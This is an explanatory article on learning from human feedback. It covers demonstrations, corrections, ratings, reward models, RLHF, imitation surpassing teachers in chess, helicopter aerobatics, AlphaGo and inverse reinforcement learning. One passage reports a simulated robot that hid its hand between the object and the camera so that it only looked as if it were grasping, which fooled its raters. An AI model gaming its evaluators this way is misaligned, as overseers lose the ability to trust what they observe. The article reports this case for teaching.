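# Learning from human feedback when the learner may become more capable than the rater

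## What can a demonstration, a correction and a rating teach?

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on tasks whose goal nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People instead demonstrate the task for the system to copy, correct the system when it goes wrong, or rate what it produces. Much of the early work concerned robots and video games. Since about 2022, companies have also used these methods to help train the language models behind chatbots.

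All of these methods rely on a person for instruction. The information in the feedback partly determines what happens when the system becomes better at the task than that person. A recording of someone doing a job contains different information from a judgment comparing two finished jobs, and a system can use them in different ways.

### A robot arm, a peg and a hole

A single physical task can introduce the vocabulary. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained a robot arm to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using camera images. A human operator watched and could take over with a 3D mouse, a desktop device that translates hand movements into movements of the robot arm. Researchers still use tasks like this as tests, and *Q-OIL* (2026) includes peg insertion among its robot experiments.

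The *learner* is the system being trained. A *teacher* is a person who steers the arm for all or part of the task, and a *rater* is a person who judges attempts. The same person may do both. At every moment, the learner has a camera image and must produce a movement. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to get from the image to the movement, in practice a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible movement in each situation. Training adjusts that network.

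A *reward function* scores each situation or outcome by how good it is. For the peg, the obvious choice is 1 when the peg sits in the hole and 0 otherwise. Luo, Xu and colleagues built rewards of this sort in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for jobs such as pushing a memory card into a computer motherboard. Operators steered the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of non-success, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell them apart, generally with better than 95% accuracy. A reward function makes reinforcement learning possible. The learner tries things, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever earned more reward.

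Many tasks have no such convenient test. The 2023 study also had the arm unfold a piece of cloth, a task for which success is hard to define in code. Human feedback then has to replace the reward function, and its three main forms give the learner quite different information.

When a teacher performs the whole insertion, the learner receives a *demonstration*, which is a long list of images, each paired with the movement the teacher made. The list contains no comparison of those movements with the alternatives. The simplest way to use it is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the teacher's movement from the image. Another is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward function the teacher seems to pursue and then optimises it.

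When the teacher lets the robot arm run and takes over only as the peg starts to jam, the learner receives a *correction*. The first advantage of corrections is that they cover the situations the learner itself gets into. A policy cloned from demonstrations that drifts slightly off the teacher's path sees images the teacher never recorded, makes more errors there, and drifts further. In the standard analysis, its losses can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Corrections reduce this to linear growth, assuming the teacher is near-optimal.

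A correction shows what the teacher did and when the teacher decided to take over. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of a takeover to shape the reward and the teacher's movements as examples to copy. The *RLIF* method can work from the timing alone. It assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then trains the policy to avoid takeovers.

To give a *rating*, the rater watches two finished attempts and picks the better one, or gives one attempt a score. This gives the learner no movement to copy, so it has to work out how to produce more of what the rater liked.

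### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

These forms look hard to compare, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common description. A person who gives feedback is choosing one option from a set, and tends to choose options with higher reward. To interpret the feedback, the learner's designers must specify what the options were and which course of robot behaviour (a *trajectory*, the full sequence of situations and movements) each option stands for. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, adopted the scheme and added scores to it. Applied to the peg, it looks like this:

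| Feedback | What the person does | Options available | What the choice implies if the person chose perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Steers the arm from start to finish | Every trajectory the person could have shown | No other trajectory in the set has a higher reward |
| Correction | Moves the arm off its course midway | Every change to the current trajectory | The changed trajectory is at least as good as the original |
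| Comparison | Picks one of two attempts | The two attempts | The chosen attempt is at least as good as the other |
| Score | Marks one attempt from 1 to 10 | The numbers on the scale | The attempt's reward matches the number |

People do not choose perfectly, so the scheme makes the choice a matter of probability. For an option c with reward r(c), the chance that the person picks it is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

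where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. The learner can then reason backwards, from the choice it observed to the reward functions that would have made that choice likely.

Feedback gives information only about how the options in its option set differ. If a rater compares two attempts that both end with the peg in the hole, the answer may show that a smooth approach is better than a rough one, but not whether the peg belongs in the hole, because both attempts put it there. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot walks around a rug. A comparison between two routes to the same goal rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug but leaves the value of the goal undetermined.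 A full demonstration rules out more, because its option set includes routes that never reach the goal. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative early on and comparisons were more informative later.

The drawback of a demonstration is that nobody observes the set of options the demonstrator chose from. The designers have to guess it, and a wrong guess distorts the inferred reward. This matters a good deal when the learner might outdo its teacher. Suppose an operator guides a robot arm slowly through the last centimetre of an insertion because moving any faster with the 3D mouse would cause a jam. If the designers assume that the operator chose among all the trajectories the arm could execute, they will infer that slowness is desirable. If they assume that the operator chose only among the trajectories he or she could manage, they will infer that moving slowly was the best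 of those, and that a faster insertion may still earn a higher reward.

### From comparisons to a number

For a choice between two options the general formula shrinks to one that statisticians have used since 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a learner playing a game or controlling a simulated robot. Write R₁ and R₂ for the total reward in each clip, and set β to 1. Then

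P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the first is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every clip's reward doesn't change the probabilities. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings is similarly used to predict the chance that one beats the other.

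In practice R₁ and R₂ are unknown and have to be inferred from the rater's answers. A neural network, the *reward model*, assigns a number to each clip, the formula turns each pair of numbers into a predicted preference, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the rater's answers. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. If the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chooses that clip and 1.31 when the rater chooses the other.

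The reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch in practice. Christiano and colleagues asked for human judgement on less than 1% of their learner's interactions and used the reward model to score the rest.

### The same procedure for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for optimising a policy against a reward model fitted to human ratings. The version that became standard for language models appeared in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its text generator GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The policy of a language model is a rule for choosing the next word, given the text so far. The training has three steps:

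1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers word by word. This is behavioural cloning, with words where the robot had movements.
2. *Fitting a reward model.* The model produces several answers to the same request, people indicate which they prefer, and a second network learns to predict their preferences.
3. *Optimising the policy.* The model answers further requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

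Demonstrations therefore set the policy's starting point, and ratings determine how it changes from there. This method does not use corrections, which were so useful with the robot arm. During the third step, human judgement affects the policy only through the reward model, which approximates it. Some later methods merge the last two steps. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons using a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model. In either case, the policy learns from the raters' preferences.

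### Doing, judging and two kinds of mistake

Demonstrations draw on a person's skill at doing the task, while ratings draw on skill at judging it, and a person can judge a task well without being able to do it well. An operator who cannot insert a peg with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance using a 3D mouse can still see that it has jammed. Luo and colleagues built *RLIF* on the premise that, for many problems, detecting a mistake is easier than correcting it well. In their simulations, the artificial teacher used one policy to act and another to decide whether the learner was doing badly, and the judging policy could be much better than the acting one. Christiano and colleagues likewise aimed at tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. For example, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human comparisons.

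In a takeover, a person uses both skills, judging when to intervene and then performing the movements. Robotics researchers have become wary of assuming that the movements are good. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, treats takeovers as varying in quality, and *OHP-RL* (2026) uses them as reference signals for updating the policy instead of as demonstrations to imitate.

Judging a task can be harder than doing it, though. Someone who can fit a peg into a hole by touch may misjudge the same insertion on video, because video doesn't show the force of contact. How much harm a misjudgement does depends on whether the rater repeats it.

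*Random error* differs from case to case. A rater might blink, press the wrong key, or pick arbitrarily between two nearly equal attempts. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 above to about 0.71 and caps the predicted preference at 0.95, however large the difference between the attempts. Random error averages out with more data. If answers are independent and each is right with probability 0.73, the majority of 25 answers is right more than 99% of the time.

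*Shared error* affects every rating in the same way, so collecting more ratings does not remove it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the 2017 research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Anyone watching through that camera would have made the same mistake. Even with twenty-five raters, the reward model would have learned to predict their ratings accurately and would have rewarded the wrong behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues to the scene, which changed what the raters could see.

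### What can hold a learner back, and what counts as surpassing

The teacher's performance limits a learner that clones demonstrations. The learner does best on its training objective by copying the teacher's movements exactly, including bad habits, and the objective does not reward better movements.

The rater's judgement limits a learner that optimises ratings. According to the OpenAI post, the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct. The range of attempts that people have rated also limits the learner. Metz and colleagues trained their reward models on a fixed collection of attempts and did not expect learners to surpass the expert easily, because behaviour much better than anything in the collection falls outside what the reward model has learned to score. Gathering new ratings as the learner improves eases that problem if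 the rater can still tell which attempt is better.

*The learner's capacity* limits what it can learn from any kind of feedback. A policy will fail to put a peg in a hole, however well people teach it, if its camera is too coarse to show the gap between them, its network is too small, or its training run is too short.

A learner has surpassed its teacher only if it scores higher than the teacher on a measure the teacher did not supply. The peg task has two such measures, the share of attempts that succeed and the seconds each attempt takes. On the memory-card task in the 2024 study, the learner trained by reinforcement with human corrections succeeded in 100% of attempts and took 4.8 seconds, against 29% and 8.3 seconds for behavioural cloning. Luo and colleagues call their cycle times superhuman, but these figures compare the learner with a poor copy of the human operators, which is easier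 to beat than the operators themselves.

With language models, it is often hard to measure whether the learner has outdone its teachers. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is strong evidence that the training gave labellers more of what they liked. It does not show that the model outdid the people who taught it, because human preference was both the training signal and the measure of success, and GPT-3 was not the teacher. Programs allow a cleaner comparison when they either pass their tests or fail them. For a poem, there may be no comparable test. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true reward function may not exist where people can judge quality only by subjective and perhaps inconsistent preferences.

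## Can a learner that only imitates outperform its teachers?

A learner that imitates many teachers can outperform every one of them, as long as it does not imitate them exactly. Board games are convenient for testing this because results and ratings measure a player's skill without relying on the teacher's opinion. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses chess, and defines transcendence as a model scoring higher than the best of the experts whose data it learned from. The paper first proves that exact imitation can never achieve this.

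### Why exact imitation falls short

Suppose that k experts have labelled a large collection of situations, and that each expert is equally likely to have labelled any given one. In chess a situation is a position and a label is a move. Expert i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). The learner's penalty for each recorded move is the same logarithmic one that trains a reward model. With unlimited data, the learner gets the lowest average penalty by matching the frequencies in the record. Its policy is then the average of the experts' policies:

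f(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Now give every move a reward. A player's expected reward in a position is the sum, over all possible moves, of each move's reward times the probability of playing it. That sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging several players' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. Writing R for expected reward over all test positions,

R(f) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ).

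Three experts who score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 therefore produce a learner that scores 0.5. This result, the paper's Proposition 1, holds for any reward function and any number of experts. The proof assumes the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, so a bigger network or a longer training run would not change the result.

### Choosing the most probable move

A trained model can play moves at different frequencies from those it learned. Language models have a setting called *temperature*, written τ, which usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If the best of four moves has probability 0.5 and the others 0.167 each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the best move's probability to 0.75, and a temperature of 0.25 raises it to 0.96. When τ is close to zero, the model plays its most probable move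 nearly every time.

This breaks the argument from linearity, because the learner's choice now depends only on which probability is largest. In effect, the experts vote on each position and the learner plays the winning move. Zhang and colleagues proved that the learner can beat the best expert at some sufficiently low temperature if and only if this vote does. They also described two cases in which the vote beats the best expert.

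One case is a single expert who plays the best move except when he lapses and picks a move at random. If he lapses 40% of the time and there are four moves, he plays the best move with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A learner that copies him exactly also plays the best move 70% of the time, while one that always plays his most common move plays the best move every time. The second learner would still always play the best move if the expert lapsed 90% of the time, because he would play it with probability 0.325 and each of the others with probability 0.225.

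In the other case, several experts are skilled in different areas. For example, one chess player might know every opening, another every middlegame and a third every endgame. Each phase makes up a third of the test positions. Outside their own phase, the players guess among four moves, only one of which is good.

| Chance of the good move | Openings | Middlegames | Endgames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
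| Opening expert | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Middlegame expert | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Endgame expert | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Learner sampling from the mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner playing the most probable move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an opening, the good move has an average probability of (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.5, and each bad move has (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.167. The good move has the highest average because the two players who don't know the opening spread their probability evenly across the moves. This works even though the learner doesn't know which player is good at which phase. The learner can outperform every player only if the test covers more than one phase, because the endgame expert would already score 1.0 on a test made up entirely of endgames.

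The learner can outperform its teachers this way only if their mistakes are scattered. Suppose instead that all three players share a bad habit. In a tenth of the positions in every phase, each of them makes a tempting capture with probability 0.7 and the good move with probability 0.3. The mixture has the same proportions, so a learner that samples from it finds the good move 30% of the time. A learner that plays the most probable move makes the capture every time and scores zero on those positions, worse than any of its teachers. Adding a hundred more players with the same habit, or a million more of their games, would not correct the mistake, because the proportions would stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The mistake is hard to see from the overall score, since the learner still averages 0.9 while each player averages 0.48.

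### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on human games from Lichess, an online chess server. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers trained three models, capping the ratings of the players in the training data at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

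At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper reports a rating closer to 1450 for the 1000 model. Even 1450 would be a large gain, since under the standard Elo formula a player with a 450-point lead can expect to score about 93 points in 100 games. The two models exceeded the highest player rating in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

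For every position in 100 games by the 1000 model, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after the low-temperature move and after moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low-temperature moves raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, and much of the gain came from a small number of positions where they raised it by more than 5. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes the blunders.

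Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to the low diversity of its data. They propose that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. To support this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found the least variety in the data capped at 1500 and the most in the data capped at 1000. The measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. It also compares only three datasets, which differ in strength as well as diversity. Limited network capacity would produce much the same pattern, since a network of this size may not be able to play much better than 1500 without seeing the board. All the models were the same size, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

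The paper reports evidence that voting removes errors, but acknowledges that it has no evidence of a model producing solutions that a human expert could not have devised. It also reports that several language models scored better on reading-comprehension questions at a lower temperature, which suggests that the effect is not limited to chess. That test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it does not show that the models outperformed them.

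### Experts who write about what they know

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to have labelled any situation. This is not true of ordinary text, since lawyers write a larger share of published text about law than about cryptography. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, dropped the assumption and found that even a learner that samples at the frequencies in its data can then beat its best teacher.

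Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, both score 60%. If each wrote half the text on both subjects, a learner copying the mixture would also score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, the learner would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that an imitator can do better than both only if

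E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over test questions, r is an expert's expected reward on question x, and g is the probability that a training example about x came from that expert. In other words, people have to write more about the things they are better at. Meeting the condition is not enough by itself. If the lawyer were better at everything and also wrote more about everything, the condition would hold, but mixing in the cryptographer's answers would only lower the score.

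The researchers used an invented encyclopaedia to test three ways a model could outperform the experts it imitates. They took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could already have learned the facts, and had simulated experts write paragraphs from partly wrong copies of it. In a test of voting, 100 experts each had about 20% of the facts right and made independent errors. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on their paragraphs and answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts. In a test of specialisation, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but the model was still nearly perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas.

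The hardest test used questions that no expert could answer alone. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, and the question would be where the book's author was born. A larger model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these correctly, against 20% for a method that guessed from simple statistical shortcuts. Writing out the intermediate step raised accuracy to more than 60%. In these experiments, this is the closest imitation comes to going beyond what any single teacher knew, though every fact in the answer still came from a teacher. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

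Unlike voting alone, specialisation offers some protection against errors that most people share. If most people hold the same false belief about a medicine, a learner can still answer correctly when the pharmacists who know better write more about it than everyone else does. If most of the text on the subject repeats the false belief, the most probable answer will be false. The outcome depends on who wrote the data, which the builders of a large text collection may not know.

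### The manoeuvre a helicopter pilot meant to fly

Voting works when a learner chooses from a list of moves, but a helicopter's controls vary continuously, and the average of several flights may be a path that no helicopter can fly. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) dealt with this problem in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, where they taught a remote-controlled helicopter to perform aerobatics. Their expert pilot could not fly the manoeuvres perfectly, but his attempts went wrong in different ways.

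They treated each flight as a distorted recording of a single intended path that nobody had observed. Their algorithm started with a rough model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, then alternated between two steps. It stretched or compressed each recording in time to line up with its current guess at the intended path, and it used that alignment to compute a new path that was close to all the recordings and that the helicopter could plausibly fly. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), a later account, reports that the pilot typically flew about ten demonstrations of a manoeuvre, of which the researchers used the best five or so.

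Some of the pilot's errors carried over from one moment to the next instead of looking like random noise. During flips, the helicopter drifted slowly away from its starting point. To account for this, the researchers gave each recording its own drift term. They also told the algorithm that a good flip stays in roughly the same place, which the pilot knew but could not quite achieve. The learner therefore drew on the pilot's judgment of what makes a good flip as well as his flying skill.

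A separate control program then computed how to follow the intended path. The helicopter flew a "tic-toc", swinging back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, on the first attempt, though paths the researchers designed by hand had failed repeatedly. In a full airshow, its average distance from the intended path was 3.29 metres on the first flight and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers improved their model of the helicopter with data from its own flights. It also performed "chaos", a manoeuvre that combines flips with fast spinning, although the pilot had demonstrated only the flips.

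According to Abbeel and colleagues, the pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Plots of the flight paths also show that the helicopter usually kept closer to the intended path than he did. This evidence is weaker than a chess rating, because the algorithm inferred the intended path from his flights and no outside judge scored the two performances. The helicopter also did more than imitate, since engineers supplied knowledge of what a good manoeuvre looks like and the control program optimised a reward for staying on the path. Other methods infer the reward itself, for example from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best.

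### AlphaGo and the use of wins and losses

DeepMind first trained its Go program AlphaGo to imitate human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time in positions it had not trained on. Quanta Magazine (2017) describes the players as top amateurs.

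The researchers then made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. They scored each move only by the game's result, +1 for the winner's moves and −1 for the loser's, and training made the winner's moves more probable. The retrained copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The copy started out identical to the original, so the improvement came from the further training on wins and losses. Without looking ahead, the copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

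The full program added a search through possible continuations and a second network that estimated who was winning. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Search and imitation both contributed a great deal to that result. The network trained on human moves worked better for choosing candidate moves in the search than the stronger network trained on wins. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

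A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement that human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and trained its network to predict the moves the program selected after searching and the winner of each game (*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). Predicting recorded moves is still imitation, but here the teacher was the program's own search, which improved along with the network. Searching ahead produced better moves than the network's first guess, the network learned to predict those moves, and the better network made the next search stronger.

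AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that this took three days of training and that the program came up with new moves. The chess models could not have found new moves reliably. They gained about 450 to 500 points at most, and only in positions where good moves were already the most common in the human record. AlphaGo Zero could try a move that people rarely or never played and keep it if it led to wins. A computer can use the rules of Go to determine the winner of millions of games, so the program could learn a good move without anyone recognising it as good.

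## Can a learner infer what a demonstrator was trying to do, and do it better?

A learner can outperform a demonstrator if it infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then pursues that goal with more skill. The rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo did not have to infer its goal. For tasks without such rules, inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations, and the learner can then optimise that function. For example, a clumsy demonstration of putting a peg in a hole can still show that the peg belongs there, so the demonstrator's clumsiness need not limit the learner.

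The usual versions of this method still produce learners that are, at best, about as good as the demonstrator. To do better, a learner needs information that the demonstrations do not contain, and researchers have tried several sources for it.

### Why the usual method stays close to the demonstrator

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because nothing else earns more. An algorithm therefore needs a way to choose among reward functions, and it usually looks for one that makes the demonstrations close to optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw. If a demonstrator takes a pointless detour, the algorithm looks for a reward that makes the detour worthwhile, and a learner that optimises this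 reward takes the detour too.

A method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 makes the limit easy to see. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might be speed, collisions and leaving the road. Nobody knows the weights w. If μ lists how much of each feature a driver accumulates over time, the driver's total reward is w · μ, and the difference between the learner and the expert is

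V(learner) − V(expert) = w · (μ(learner) − μ(expert)).

A learner that matches the expert's feature totals earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights on those features are. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) points out that such a learner does about as well as the expert even when the expert does badly.

Their own method also needs to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. They set up a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert's. The opponent may not reverse a feature's sign, for example by rewarding collisions. The best policy in this game is never worse than the expert's. If it beats the expert on every feature, it is better whatever the true weights are.

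Syed and Schapire tested this in a small driving simulator. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The matching method copied both the speed and the collisions, while the new method kept the speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, and the matching method copied that too. The new method drove at medium speed without any collisions, as it also did when given no expert at all. With the bad expert, the good driving therefore came from what the researchers knew about the features, not from the demonstrations. When researchers do not know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative, but the guaranteed improvement then falls to zero and the method goes back to copying.

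### Goals and mistakes can look the same

Suppose a chess player keeps leaving his queen where his opponent can take it. He may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Both explanations predict the same moves, so watching more of his games would not show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process that turns the person's goals into behaviour, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the learner can predict every action the person would ever take.

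A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that three useless explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wanted to take exactly these actions.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wanted the opposite of every action.

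Reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible explanation of a person's behavior also gives an explanation of about the same length, so a learner cannot use simplicity to distinguish the person's goals from their exact opposite. The researchers argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is much longer than the useless ones because it has to specify each bias in detail.

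They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation cannot supply. Syed and Schapire make one when they assume the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad. Another common one is that people usually choose the better option and err at random. A learner that assumes this can allow for occasional slips, but it will interpret a mistake that someone makes every time as something the person wants.

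### Learning from a ranking

Someone who ranks demonstrations from worst to best supplies information about which differences between them matter. Brown, Goo and colleagues built a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) around this. They tested it on Atari video games, where it works as follows:

1. *Rank the demonstrations.* The researchers partly trained a program to play each game, saved copies of it at different stages and recorded 12 games of varying quality. They ranked these games by their true scores.
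2. *Cut out pairs of clips.* They repeatedly picked two of the recorded games and took a short clip from each, labelling the clip from the higher-ranked game as better. For most of the Atari titles, this produced 6,000 pairs. Some labels were wrong, since a poor game can contain a good stretch. The clip from the better game never started earlier than the other clip, which encouraged a reward that rises as play progresses.
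3. *Fit a reward function.* The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry penalty as for human comparisons. They covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the model could not simply read them.
4. *Optimise the reward.* A new learner played for 50 million frames, with the reward model scoring its play.

When demonstrations are ranked, the reward function has to fit their order. Suppose an operator inserts a peg three times, taking 12, 10 and 8 seconds, and someone ranks the fastest attempt highest. The usual method would look for a reward function under which 8 seconds is about as good as possible. A reward function that fits the ranking may instead keep rising as the time falls, and a learner that optimises it might finish in 5 seconds. But the ranking does not show at what point faster stops being better. If any insertion under 6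 seconds damaged the part, the learned reward could still favour a 5-second insertion.

In theory, rankings also narrow down the possible reward functions quickly. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) calculates that under idealised conditions each random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of them. Real comparisons are less informative because they come from a few similar demonstrations, not every possible way of behaving.

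### Results on Atari games

The T-REX learner beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when the rankings came from the true score. The table also shows a second experiment, in which people ranked the same recordings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Learner, ranked by true score | Learner, ranked by people | Accuracy of people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
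| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

Cloning the same recordings produced a player worse than the average demonstration in every game, so the ranking made a large difference. The demonstrations were weak, though, because they came from a program that the researchers had stopped training early. The figures in the table also overstate typical performance, because the researchers trained each learner three times and reported the run with the best average score. A user without access to the true score could not make that choice.

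In simulated robotics tasks, the learner often did the same thing as the demonstrator, only faster. In the worst demonstrations for a running robot, the robot crawled about 12.5 units. The T-REX learner crawled too, but covered 46.9 units. A learner trained on the true reward covered 199. T-REX could infer from the ranking that going further was better, but it did not discover a proper run from recordings of crawling. With better demonstrations, it learned a nearly optimal gait and covered 143 units, compared with 90 for the best demonstration. It failed with a four-legged robot, covering 7 units after demonstrations that reached 55.

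### When people do the ranking or the playing

For the second Atari experiment, Brown and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to watch two recordings side by side and choose the better performance. They collected six answers for each pair, took the majority choice and dropped pairs without a clear winner. The paper's main text gives the accuracy of the resulting labels as 63% to 88%, but its detailed results list 58.6% for the game Enduro. The learner beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

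Label accuracy alone does not explain why the learner succeeded in some games and failed in others. In Beam Rider, where 63% of the labels were correct, it did as well as it had with perfect rankings. In Enduro, where accuracy was slightly lower, it scored almost nothing, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the noisy labels. In Hero, it had failed even with perfect rankings, so more accurate workers would not have helped. Some wrong labels probably do little harm because they compare recordings of nearly equal quality. Mislabeling two very different recordings would distort the reward function more, but both mistakes count equally in the reported accuracy.

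In a separate test, the researchers replaced the program's recordings with games played by human novices and again used the true score to rank them. The learner beat the best novice in three of five games, scoring 6,869 against 875 in Q*bert, 1,092 against 470 in Space Invaders and 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. It lost in Ms Pacman, with 551 against 1,360, and in Montezuma's Revenge, with 0 against 2,600. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

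The method is meant for demonstrations by humans that are also ranked by humans, but neither Atari test combined the two. Brown and colleagues showed that explicit rankings are sometimes unnecessary. In the robotics tasks, they ordered the demonstrations by when the program had produced them during its training, assuming it was improving. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings.

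### High scores from a poor reward function

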